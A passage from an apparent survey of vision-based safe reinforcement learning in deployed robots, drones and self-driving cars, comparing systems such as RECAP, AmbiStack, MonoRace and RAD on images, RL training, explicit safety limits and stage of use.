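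Ultra, an American company, has robots that pack online orders in customers' warehouses. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplies the model, Ultra reports that a robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it had trouble. If that figure is a share of working time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human help.

The charts in the account label Ultra's models as supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples with known correct actions. Ultra's robots therefore fail the second test, though they pass the first and fourth. Physical Intelligence had published an RL-trained model three months earlier, so the lack of an RL method can't explain the choice of supervised fine-tuning.

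### Arms trained by trial and error

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe that RL-trained model and the method behind it, called RECAP. The robot has two arms and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. After initial training on demonstrations, RECAP improves the model in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, a human operator watches and can take over by remote control. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
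2. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success.
3. The algorithm uses those estimates to mark each recorded action as better or worse than a set standard. Human corrections always count as better.
4. The policy trains on all the actions together with their marks. When it later runs on the robot, it receives the "better" mark as an instruction.

In one task, which came from a factory, the robot had ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, attach a label and place the box in a crate. In each of two rounds, the researchers collected 600 attempts without human help and 360 with interventions. The number of boxes completed per hour dropped after the first round and then rose to about twice its original level. About 90% of attempts succeeded at folding and labelling, and most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. Physical Intelligence says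 that the factory used the boxes for real packaging, which makes this a field trial.

The reward subtracts 1 for every time step and a large fixed amount for a failed attempt, with no separate penalty for excessive force, dangerous movement or damage. Damage lowers the reward only if it leads the person judging the attempt to call it a failure. A rough movement that produces an acceptable box a few seconds sooner gets a higher reward than a gentle one. RECAP therefore fails the third test, although human operators supervised some attempts and could correct serious mistakes.

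Amin and colleagues retrained their model in batches and suggested continuous learning for later work. *SOP* (2026) does this with a fleet of robots that send their experience to a central learner in the cloud and receive updated policies while they work. The researchers ran the system with RECAP and, separately, with learning from human corrections, on tasks that included folding cloth. Learning on the job could greatly shorten training, but each update changes a policy that someone has already checked for safety.

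AgiBot (2025), a Shanghai robot maker, announced that its real-world RL system was running on a pilot production line with Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer, and called this the first use of real-world RL in industrial robotics. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) also calls the project a manufacturing pilot. *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports the company's claim that robots can learn new skills within tens of minutes.

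AgiBot has since expanded its work with Longcheer. AgiBot (2026) reported in April that several of its G2 robots were working beside human operators on Longcheer's tablet production lines. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots that ran around the clock on such a line from 23 to 28 June. They loaded, unloaded and moved parts accurately to within 1 millimetre, and distinguished good products from faulty ones with a reported success rate of 100%.

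These reports justify the claim that RL now runs a tablet factory only if the policies from the 2025 pilot, or others trained the same way, were controlling the robots in 2026. The Shanghai government calls the June run "prototype validation", which suggests a field trial even though the robots were doing production work. The 100% figure is also hard to interpret without a count of faulty products, because a robot that encountered only a few could achieve it by luck.

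Ambi Robotics explicitly considers damage to goods when training AmbiStack, a robot that stacks items on pallets. It uses RL in simulation, with a reward based on models of each item's stability, friction and crushability. The company says the system is in commercial operation. Ambi Robotics (2026) also announced that it had linked AmbiStack to truck-unloading robots from Pickle Robot, so that packages can move from trailer to pallet automatically.

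According to the company, AmbiStack passes the second and fourth tests. It's unclear whether it passes the third, because the reward combines crushability with the aim of building dense pallets. A tighter stack can therefore make up for a somewhat higher risk of crushed boxes, with no stated limit on that trade-off. It's also unclear whether AmbiStack passes the first test. Ambi describes a vision system that analyses and tracks the items and a planning system trained through simulation, but this doesn't establish whether the planner works from images or from a list of measured boxes.

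### Limits placed around the learning

The waste-sorting robots described by Herzog and colleagues come closer to a full example of vision-based safe reinforcement learning. They worked at stations with separate trays for recycling, compost and landfill, where office workers often put items in the wrong tray. A robot received a reward of 1 for moving a misplaced object to the correct tray and 0 otherwise. Its policy received a colour image of 640 by 512 pixels and a second image with a coloured dot on each misplaced object. A separate vision network, trained on labelled pictures, added the dots.

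About once a second, the robot chose its next movement in four steps:

1. It drew 128 candidate movements.
2. It moved any candidate that lay outside a permitted area back to the boundary. For the arm, the area was a box around and above the trays. For the wheels, it was a rectangle in front of the station.
3. A network used the images to estimate how likely each candidate was to lead to a correct sort.
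4. The robot drew new candidates close to the 13 best, limited and scored them the same way, and carried out the best one.

During the movement, the robot also stopped if any part except its fingers was about to hit an obstacle on a three-dimensional map built with data from depth sensors. It also stopped if the force at its wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 0.7-kilogram object.

These limits applied during training as well as afterwards, which was essential because the robots gathered 9,527 hours of experience in the real world. Twenty of them practised in "robot classrooms", where they recorded 540,000 attempts in four months. Twenty-three robots served 30 stations in three office buildings and contributed another 32,500 attempts.

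In nine difficult scenes recreated in the classrooms, the final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects. It sorted 67% without real-world training data, 70% without memory of earlier images, and 59% without the dots. Memory helped partly because the correct action depended on where an object had come from, which a single image might not show once the robot had lifted it.

The robots performed worse on the waste that people actually left. Herzog and colleagues measured contamination, the weight of misplaced objects, before and after the robots worked. The largest reduction, 53%, came from only 15 station visits when few people were in the offices. In a busier period with 277 visits, the reduction was 39%. The robots encountered overflowing trays, tightly packed waste and objects too large for the gripper, all of which were less common in the classrooms.

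The third test is hard to judge here. The box is an explicit constraint, and the policy can choose only movements that satisfy it. But the box doesn't change with what the camera detects, and the other safeguards rely on depth and force sensors. The network estimates the chance of a successful sort, but it doesn't estimate danger and has no cost budget. A strict reader would describe this as vision-based RL inside a conventional safety system. The published results measure sorting, so they don't show how often the safeguards had to stop a robot.

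Humanoid, which builds robots for production lines and warehouses, connects a force limit more closely to the learning. Its *KinetIQ Ascend* describes RL on real two-armed robots, starting from policies trained by imitation. If the force at the wrist crosses a threshold, the robot stops and plays its latest commands in reverse to pull the arm back. The attempt also ends, so the robot cannot earn the success reward. Humanoid reports that this reflex triggered less often as training continued.

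The company gives these results for three tasks:

| Task | Success before RL | Success after RL | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking steel rings from a bin and placing them on a conveyor | not stated | not stated | up 42% |
| Picking an item from a container and handing it to a person | 80% | 98% | up 85% |
| Lifting a container with both arms | 78% | 99% | more than doubled |

To check whether gains came from RL, Humanoid had its robots use the original policy, unchanged by training, in about 10% of attempts. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose just as much, so the increase couldn't be attributed to RL. The company says it measured all the reported gains against this kind of simultaneous baseline.

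Humanoid's claim to be on course for full reliability is less well supported. The company bases it on the similarity between training on real robots and simulated training that later reached 100% success. A robot would need to succeed about 3,000 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 99.9% target. At a 99% success rate, a robot that repeats its task 2,000 times a day still fails about 20 times.

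Ending an attempt when the robot crosses a force threshold also discourages forceful grasps less than a cost budget would. Suppose a gentle grasp succeeds in 90 of 100 picks and never crosses the threshold, while a forceful grasp succeeds in 92, crosses the threshold in 5 and fails in the other 3. If only success earns a reward, the policy will prefer the forceful grasp, and a robot that makes 2,000 picks a day will cross the threshold about 100 times a day. A budget of one force stop per 100 picks would allow the forceful grasp in at most one pick in five.

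Humanoid says that safety enters the reward "implicitly", which doesn't meet the third test. It presents the force threshold mainly as protection for the hardware, although the handover task puts a person within the robot's reach. Unlike the learner in the hard HASARD tasks, Humanoid's robots didn't become almost inactive under such a rule, probably because they could already complete most attempts before RL began. The company still describes training at customer sites as something in the future, so this work is at the laboratory stage.

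All the systems in the next table run on real machines, so they differ only on the first three tests and the stage of use. "Not shown" means the public evidence discussed above is inconclusive.

| System | Policy uses images | RL trained it | Explicit safety limit in the learning | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust.AI's Carter | not shown | not shown | not shown | field trial at ShipLab |
| Nomagic's VLA | yes | not shown | not shown; separate harness | commercial service |
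| Ultra's packing robots | yes | no | not shown | commercial service |
| Physical Intelligence's box assembly | yes | yes | no | field trial |
| AgiBot's 2025 pilot | not shown | yes, company claim | not shown | field trial |
| AmbiStack | not shown | yes, company claim | no; crushability is part of the reward | commercial service |
| Google's waste sorting | yes | yes | partly; fixed limits on movement | field trial, 2021–2022 |
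| Humanoid's factory tasks | yes | yes | partly; a force stop ends the attempt | laboratory |

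## Which drones fly this way?

Camera-guided drones trained with reinforcement learning have beaten champion pilots on a racetrack and flown through a forest at 7 metres per second. Most of them learned to avoid crashes only because crashing lowered their reward. Two research projects also train the drone to estimate danger from its camera images. Based on the public evidence, their prototypes meet all four tests for a full case.

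### Goals and limits in the air

The drones in this section are quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. What they must avoid depends on the job:

| Job | Goal | What the drone must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Photograph every part of a bridge, tunnel or power line | Touching the structure, running out of charge beside it |
| Delivery | Bring a parcel to an address quickly | People, buildings, forbidden airspace, flying too high, using up the battery reserve |
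| Search | Cover as much ground as possible | Trees and rubble, losing the charge needed to return |
| Racing | Pass every gate in order in the shortest time | Gates, the ground, other drones, leaving the course |

A camera helps a drone detect obstacles and people. Other instruments measure altitude, position and battery charge, and a conventional program can check each against a fixed limit.

### Why stopping is not always safe

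A warehouse cart can usually stop and wait, but a quadrotor that switches off its motors 10 metres up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. The closest it can come to stopping is hovering, which drains the battery, requires the drone to estimate its own motion continuously, and doesn't help if something is flying towards it.

A quadrotor also needs space to stop and hover. It brakes by tilting backwards, and a tilt of 30 degrees in level flight slows it by about 5.7 metres per second squared. With a 0.1-second delay before braking, it needs 1.1 metres to stop from 3 metres per second and 5 metres to stop from 7 metres per second.

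The camera tilts with the drone. If a forward camera has a vertical field of view of 60 degrees, tilting back by 30 degrees puts everything at the drone's own height on the bottom edge of the picture. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that this problem kept a rival policy near 3 metres per second even when its target speed was much higher.

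### Racing with a camera

Autonomous racing drones were slow until recently. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that top speeds at competitions held alongside a robotics conference rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. In June 2022, a drone flown by an RL policy outraced three human champions in Zurich. But according to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), a motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position almost perfectly, so it did not depend on a camera.

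Swift, a racing drone that Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, used its own sensors to beat champion pilots. It estimated its position from a stereo camera, a motion sensor and a network that detected the gates, and an RL policy then chose the thrust and rotation rates. It reached about 22 metres per second. *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that Swift's developers still needed motion capture to tune the system to the track, and that Swift crashed in 40% of its races against humans.

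Geles and colleagues removed the position estimate altogether. Their drone flew a racetrack at up to 40 km/h in four repeating steps:

1. The camera sends 60 images a second to a computer on the ground.
2. A neural network marks the inner edges of the gates, and the computer shrinks the result to 84 by 84 pixels.
3. The policy takes this outline and its last three actions, and outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates.
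4. A simple controller on the drone converts these commands into motor speeds.

The video link adds a delay of 33 milliseconds, during which the drone travels 37 centimetres at top speed.

During training, the simulator drew only the outlines of the gates, which took less than a tenth of a millisecond per image. The policy received a reward of 0.5 for each metre of progress towards the next gate, plus smaller rewards for passing gates and keeping them in view. Hitting a gate or the ground subtracted 4, cancelling the reward for 8 metres of progress. The work penalises crashes but sets no limit on how often the drone may crash, so it fails the third test.

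Others have since trained drones on images with world models. *Dream to Fly* (2025) reports flights at up to 9 metres per second by a real quadrotor that responded to computer-generated images rather than a live camera. *SkyDreamer* (2025) uses real camera images, reduced to rough outlines of the gates, and its policy commands the motors directly. The drone flew an inverted loop without outside help.

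### The drone that beat the champions

MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won the main time trial at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, then a knockout tournament against three human world champions. It completed two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds and reached 28.23 metres per second, or about 100 km/h. In a race between two of the human pilots, the winner took 19.14 seconds. The published results don't include finishing times for the final.

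The drone had one ordinary camera. A neural network found the gates in each image, and the system used the geometry of their corners to calculate the drone's position. It then combined this position with readings from a motion sensor. The policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, received the combined estimate and sent commands to the motors 500 times a second.

RL trained only this last part. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, the researcher Guido de Croon explains that the team did not simulate vision during training, because the policy receives an estimated state. MonoRace therefore only partly meets the first test. Bahnam and colleagues write that the drone located itself using a map of the gates' known positions, although Live Science reports that it had no preloaded map of the course. In an unfamiliar forest, the drone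 would need another way to find its position.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies with different balances between speed and reliability. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and completed 5 of 7. All the policies had the same crash penalty, so the difference came from other settings, such as a lower maximum speed in the reward for the slower policies.

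Every policy succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, but the simulated crash rate was a poor guide to real flights because the simulator left out errors in the vision system. The 17-second policy crashed twice, both times when hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the motion sensor beyond its range. After the team replaced the out-of-range readings with predictions from a model of the drone, the policy completed all three of its remaining flights.

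Electrical interference also corrupted the camera images. One drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through a gate before crashing into the next. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, MonoRace could not detect the others and flew into one of them. Its policy had learned to avoid only the gates and the ground.

### Avoiding obstacles from depth images

Outside racing, a drone can't rely on gates in known places. Many research drones carry a depth camera, which gives a distance for each pixel.

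Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on 100-by-60-pixel depth images and the drone's speed, tilt, height, last action and direction to the goal. The policy outputs, 100 times a second, a thrust and the angles at which the drone should fly. The reward has seven terms, including penalties for collisions and for approaching obstacles too fast. The researchers call this a "soft incentive" that can leave the drone open to severe failures, so they added a safety filter after training.

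Like the learned barrier described earlier, the filter keeps a safety score from turning negative, but it calculates the score directly from the nearest obstacle point in the depth images:

B = r² − s²

It then permits only accelerations that satisfy

B″ + α₁B′ + α₀B ≥ 0

- r is the distance to the obstacle and s the safety distance, so B is positive while the drone is far enough away.
- B′ is the rate at which B changes, and B″ is the rate at which B′ changes. B″ depends on the drone's acceleration.
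- α₁ and α₀ are positive constants that set how early the filter steps in.

If the policy's command fails the condition, the filter substitutes the closest acceleration that satisfies it. Suppose a drone flies straight at a pole at 5 metres per second, with a safety distance of half a metre and both constants set to 4. At 10 metres from the pole, the drone can hold its speed. At 6 metres, it must decelerate by at least 3.9 metres per second squared.

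The researchers tested each part of the design in eight unfamiliar simulated scenes, with 50 runs per scene. The figures are success rates at four target speeds:

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress along a clear route | 62% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| With the safety penalty added | 85% | 94% | 52% | 37% |
| With the safety filter as well | 89% | 100% | 75% | 48% |

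The penalty helped at low speeds but slightly hurt at high ones. The filter helped at every speed, but more than half of the runs at 9 metres per second failed even with it. Flying slowly also had a drawback, since the drone spent longer among dead ends and could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the failures at 3 metres per second better than collisions do.

A real drone flew ten trials at each of three speeds on each of four indoor courses, 120 flights in all. The paper reports four failures, one at 5 metres per second and three at 7. Even if all ten trials at one speed on one course succeeded, the true failure rate there could be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a policy retrained for faster flight among fewer obstacles, the drone averaged 7 metres per second over more than 35 metres of forest.

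The filter's guarantee covers only what the camera has detected. In simulations with many moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 64 of 100 runs, and most failures happened when an obstacle approached from a blind spot. The drone completed all ten real flights with a moving obstacle, but the obstacle moved at only half a metre per second.

*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes a depth-camera policy with an 86% success rate in simulation. In 20 real flights, it covered 589 metres without a collision, at up to 3.8 metres per second under trees. It had trouble backtracking in maze-like places. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) uses an event camera, whose pixels register changes in brightness. That drone reached its goal without touching anything in 14 of 17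 flights across three laboratory courses.

A drone with a depth camera and a collision penalty isn't necessarily using safe RL. *MAD* (2026) trains a drone with a world model and handles collisions by subtracting 1 from the reward. *ClearNav* (2026) uses a simulator's equations, rather than trial and error, to calculate how changing the policy would affect the flight. Its success rate in unfamiliar simulated scenes was 97.1%, compared with 90.3% for an earlier policy, and the drone also flew through real clutter. But its training penalises closeness to obstacles in every direction, while its camera covers only 89 degrees, so the policy is corrected for dangers it can't detect.

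### Estimating danger before it is close

A distant obstacle can be more dangerous than a nearer one. Suppose a drone flies forward at 3 metres per second and passes a post 2 metres to its side. A second drone is 6 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, moving left at 2 metres per second. The post will never be closer than 2 metres, but the second drone, now more than 7 metres away, will hit the first in 2 seconds.

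*Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) trains a drone policy to anticipate collisions with moving obstacles. The simulator calculates how close each obstacle will come to the drone if both stay on course, and turns the results into a map of collision risk by direction. A network learns to predict this map from a sequence of depth images. The real quadrotor doesn't have the simulator's exact positions, so its policy relies on the depth images and the predicted risk.

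*SIGN* (2025), a system that flies a drone to the place shown in a photograph, trains a collision predictor alongside its navigation policy. When the predicted chance of a collision is high, the system's corrections tend to slow the drone and turn it more sharply. In simulated flights among poles, the system succeeded 96.7% of the time and made corrections in 12.7% of cases. The real flights used the same correction settings.

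Both systems pass the third test because they include a learned estimate of danger, though neither estimate is a stated limit on how often the drone may collide.

### Limiting the chance of a collision

A chance constraint sets such a limit:

P(no unsafe state during the episode) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of any violation. With δ at 0.01, at least 99 flights in 100 must stay safe from start to finish.

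This differs from a limit on average cost, because the chance constraint ignores how long a violation lasts. In the hypothetical example below, each policy makes 1,000 flights, and a step counts as unsafe when the drone is too close to a person:

| Policy | Flights with a violation | Unsafe steps in each | Average per flight | Average of at most 0.05? | Chance of at most 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
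| A | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| C | 5 | 100 | 0.5 | no | yes |

The average doesn't distinguish frequent brief violations from rare long ones, and the chance constraint counts a moment near a person the same as a long stay. If the only possible violation is a collision that ends the flight, each flight has at most one, so the average number of collisions equals the probability of a collision and the two limits are equivalent.

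Mestres and colleagues trained a Crazyflie, a small drone, under a strict limit on average cost as a stand-in for a chance constraint. The drone had to reach a hover target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others flew straight at the drone. A state was unsafe if the drone came within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the arena's edge. They set δ to 0.05 for a ten-second episode.

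That would be a loose limit for a working drone. If each ten-second stretch had an independent 5% chance of a violation, a ten-minute flight would have a 95% chance of at least one. To reduce that chance to 1% for the whole flight, δ would have to be about 0.00017.

The guarantee is weaker still because the researchers discounted later violations. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps per episode, a violation at the end counts about 0.004% as much as one at the start. Their formula then gives an upper bound above 100 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved in practice.

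The evidence for the policy is therefore empirical. In simulation, few episodes contained a violation throughout training, while ordinary RL earned more reward but was less safe. The real Crazyflie avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the researchers don't say how many flights it made.

The same method trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture. When crawling, for example, it had to keep its head and body below 20 centimetres. Here δ was 0.1.

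The study has the most explicit safety limit of any in this section, but it does not appear to be vision-based. Both robots' policies are small, fully connected networks, and the description of the experiments mentions no images.

### From research flights to paid work

| System | Policy uses images | RL trained it | Explicit safety limit or estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geles and colleagues | yes | yes | no; crash penalty | laboratory |
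| MonoRace | partly; receives a position estimated from images | yes | no; crash penalty | field trial |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | partly; filter added after training | field trial in a forest |
| *ClearNav* | yes | no | no; penalties in training | laboratory |
| *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* | yes | yes | yes; predicted risk map | laboratory |
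| *SIGN* | yes | yes | yes; collision predictor | laboratory |
| Mestres and colleagues | no | yes | yes; limit on average cost | laboratory |

Geles, Bahnam, Zhang, Mestres and their colleagues list no separate reward or cost term for distance to people or for battery reserve. A delivery company would need those limits added to the training or enforced by other software.

None of these flights delivered a parcel or inspected a structure for a customer, so they don't show whether any commercial drone flies on an RL policy. An operator could settle the question by stating which part of the software commands the aircraft and how developers trained that part. As with Robust.AI's Carter, saying only that the drone uses "AI" wouldn't be enough.

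## What part does it play in self-driving vehicles?

On the road, RL mostly refines policies that first learned by copying human drivers. Some researchers have trained driving policies on camera images and others under stated safety limits, but none of the projects described below clearly combines the two on a real vehicle. The closest is a parking system that learned from images of reconstructed garages and then parked a real car, but its developers only penalised collisions and set no limit on them.

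### What a camera can judge on the road

| Limit | What a camera can judge directly | What else the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Vehicles, people and objects in view | Cover for blind spots, a prediction of how others will move |
| Lane and road boundaries | Painted lines, kerbs | A map or memory where snow, wear or traffic hides them |
| Speed | The number on a speed-limit sign | Wheel sensors for the car's own speed |
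| Distance | Which vehicle is ahead, and whether it is growing in the picture | An estimate in metres, or a sensor that measures it |
| Traffic rules | The colour of a light, the shape of a sign | Knowledge of which light applies and who has priority |

Distance is the hardest of these to judge from a single picture. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 35 pixels at 50 metres and 17 at 100 metres. A one-pixel error in measuring that width changes the estimated distance by about 1.5 metres at 50 metres and 6 metres at 100 metres. Radar and lidar (which uses laser pulses) measure distance directly.

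### Why training begins with imitation

A policy that starts from random actions can't practise in traffic. Recordings of human drivers are plentiful, and a policy that copies them learns many habits without anyone having to specify them as rewards. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes designing a reward for good driving as an open challenge and relies on imitation for most of what such a reward would have to specify.

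Copying works well until the policy makes a mistake. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second in the middle of its lane, with 0.8 metres between its side and the line. If it steers one degree off course, it drifts sideways by about 26 centimetres a second and reaches the line in about three seconds. Human drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain few images taken at the edge of a lane with the car pointing out of it. The policy has little to copy there, and its next action is likely to be worse than its last. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the training scenes and the scenes that result from the policy's own driving.

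A driving policy that can recover from its errors spends much less time in unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second and, in familiar scenes, makes one serious error in every 1,000 decisions. On a one-minute drive, it has a 45% chance of making at least one serious error. If it never recovers, it spends an average of 15 of the 60 seconds in unfamiliar scenes. If it recovers within a second, the average is at most 0.6 seconds.

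Imitation also treats safe and unsafe errors alike. If a human driver passed a parked van with a gap of 30 centimetres, a policy that drives 40 centimetres further from the van has copied the path as badly as one that drives 40 centimetres closer and hits it.

RL addresses both problems. The policy drives in a simulator, gets into bad positions through its own errors, and receives rewards or penalties for what happens next, so it can practise recoveries that human drivers seldom needed to make.

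### Early experiments at Wayve and Waymo

In an early experiment, the London company Wayve trained a small electric car to drive without imitation learning. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how the car learned on 250 metres of private road with a safety driver in control of the process. The policy received an image from one forward camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed. It earned reward for forward speed. An episode ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The algorithm then updated the network while the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane.

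| Policy | Training | Metres per takeover | Takeovers on the test road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | 7 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | 23 | 11 |
| RL from the raw image | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143 | 1 |
| RL from a compressed image | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | – | 0 |

These are the best results for each version, so a typical training run may have gone less well.

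When the driver took over, the policy lost only the reward it could still have earned. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so that future reward equalled at most ten decisions' worth of driving at top speed, which is a mild penalty for leaving the lane. They also point out that the training signal weakens as the policy improves, because takeovers become rare. The experiment used images, RL and a real car, but the safety limit depended mostly on the driver's judgement.

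Four years later, Lu and colleagues combined RL with imitation on a much larger scale. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and trained the policy to maximise

(expected reward) + λ × (log-likelihood of the human driver's actions)

where λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward consisted of two penalties. One grew as the car came within a metre of another vehicle, and the other as it came within a metre of the road's edge or left the road. In familiar scenes, both parts of the formula guide the policy. In unfamiliar ones, it has no human action to copy and has to rely on the reward.

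The table gives the share of simulated segments in which the car hit something or left the road. All four methods trained on the most difficult tenth of the data.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
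| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method, but across all segments it had slightly more. It also covered less ground, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. Adding a small reward for progress helped it cover more ground without making the policy much less safe.

The simulator caused some of the failures because other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Of 40 sampled failures of the combined method, 15 happened because another vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording.

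Waymo's policy worked from the positions of vehicles, lanes and traffic lights that the fleet's perception system had already computed, not from images. Lu and colleagues left an explicit safety constraint to future work.

### Practice in reconstructed streets

A driving policy that learns from images needs a simulator that can draw what the car's cameras would show after the car leaves the recorded path. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting makes this possible by fitting a large number of small coloured blobs to recordings of a real place until they reproduce the original pictures. The software can then draw the place from nearby viewpoints.

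Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, used such reconstructions to train a driving policy in three stages:

1. The network learned to detect lanes, signals and road users in images from several cameras.
2. It learned to copy human drivers from 2,000 hours of recordings.
3. It practised by RL in 3,968 reconstructed scenes with dense traffic and a high risk of collision. The researchers mixed in one imitation update for every four RL updates to keep its driving close to human.

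A run ended with a penalty when the vehicle hit a moving object, hit a fixed object, strayed too far from the human driver's path, or pointed too far away from that path's direction.

The policy collided in 8.9% of 337 reconstructed scenes that it had not trained on, or about 30 scenes. The collision rate was 22.9% when the third training stage used only imitation updates and 14.3% when it used only RL updates. The best of three rival imitation methods collided in 27.0% of scenes.

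This improvement depended on training signals that Gao and colleagues added to the penalties. The signals pushed the policy towards a sensible response, such as braking to avoid a collision ahead or steering right for an obstacle on the left. Without them, the collision ratio was 24.9%, slightly worse than with imitation alone. A penalty at the moment of impact gives the algorithm little information about which earlier action to change.

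The researchers chose these scenes because they were dangerous, so the percentages don't predict a collision rate on ordinary roads. As in Waymo's simulator, other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so they don't brake or give way in response to the car. The reconstructions also need improvement for pedestrians, low light and views that the original cameras missed. A policy that practises mainly on clear pictures of other cars may learn less about avoiding people at night.

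In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a policy trained in reconstructed scenes into a real car. The car parks using cameras on all sides, after a person marks the parking space on an image. In training, a conventional planner supplied a path whenever it could find one, and the policy copied it. The researchers gradually withdrew this help, leaving the rest of the training to RL. One penalty rose with the share of the predicted path that would hit an obstacle. Another discouraged the car from coming within a metre of one.

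The hardest spaces belonged to a mechanical car park. They were 2.1 metres wide and the car was about 1.9, which left 10 centimetres on each side. In simulation, each method made 200 attempts at each type of space:

| Method | Standard space: parked | Standard space: collided | Mechanical space: parked | Mechanical space: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner with a ready-made map | 67.5% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
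| Imitation from images | 44% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 50.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 83.5% | 11.5% | 70% | 28.5% |

The learned policy parked successfully most often, but most of its failures were collisions. The conventional planner never hit anything in these tests and failed only when it didn't find a path in time. A garage owner with a strict limit on collisions would prefer the planner if a map exists.

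Li and colleagues then ran the policy on a real car, which parked in ordinary garages and in the mechanical spaces. They say their safety measures do not yet formally guarantee safety.

### Why self-play rarely uses images

In self-play, many copies of the driving policy share one simulated world, so each copy drives in traffic that reacts to it. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does.

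The best-known example is the simulator Gigaflow. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) used it to train a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without human driving data. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

That figure depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that longer training alone did not close the gap in collisions when a self-play policy met traffic controlled by a different program. Gigaflow reduces this problem by varying the reward during training, which produces drivers with different habits. However, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an adaptation of the approach, intended for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu, could not match Gigaflow's performance.

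Driving among people is a further difficulty because copies of one policy can settle on habits that work among themselves but that people don't expect. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this divergence among the main challenges for real-world use. A little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9% in simple rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training lowered this to 16.8%, although adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. More varied roads had a larger effect, as policies trained on 50,000 maps without human data had a rate of 3.8%.

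Self-play needs so much experience that rendering a camera view for every car has been too slow. Gigaflow, for example, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. Yin et al. (2026) explain in *Pictura* that simulators with realistic views can't run nearly enough copies at once, so fast simulators give the policy simple descriptions of the scene instead.

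Researchers are trying several ways around this. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the policy drives from pixels but learns by copying an expert that labels the situations the policy gets into, as in the teacher–student method described earlier. *SHRED* (2026) mentions another approach, which joins a self-play policy to a pretrained vision network. *DriveZero* (2026) presents an RL policy that learned from structured descriptions of 922,703 recorded scenes and a separate planner that takes camera images.

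At least one vehicle developer also uses self-play. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using it to train autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events, such as a car that hesitates on a ramp and then darts out while another driver drifts across the lane. Such training doesn't establish that the resulting policy steers trucks on public roads or works from images.

### Driving under a stated limit

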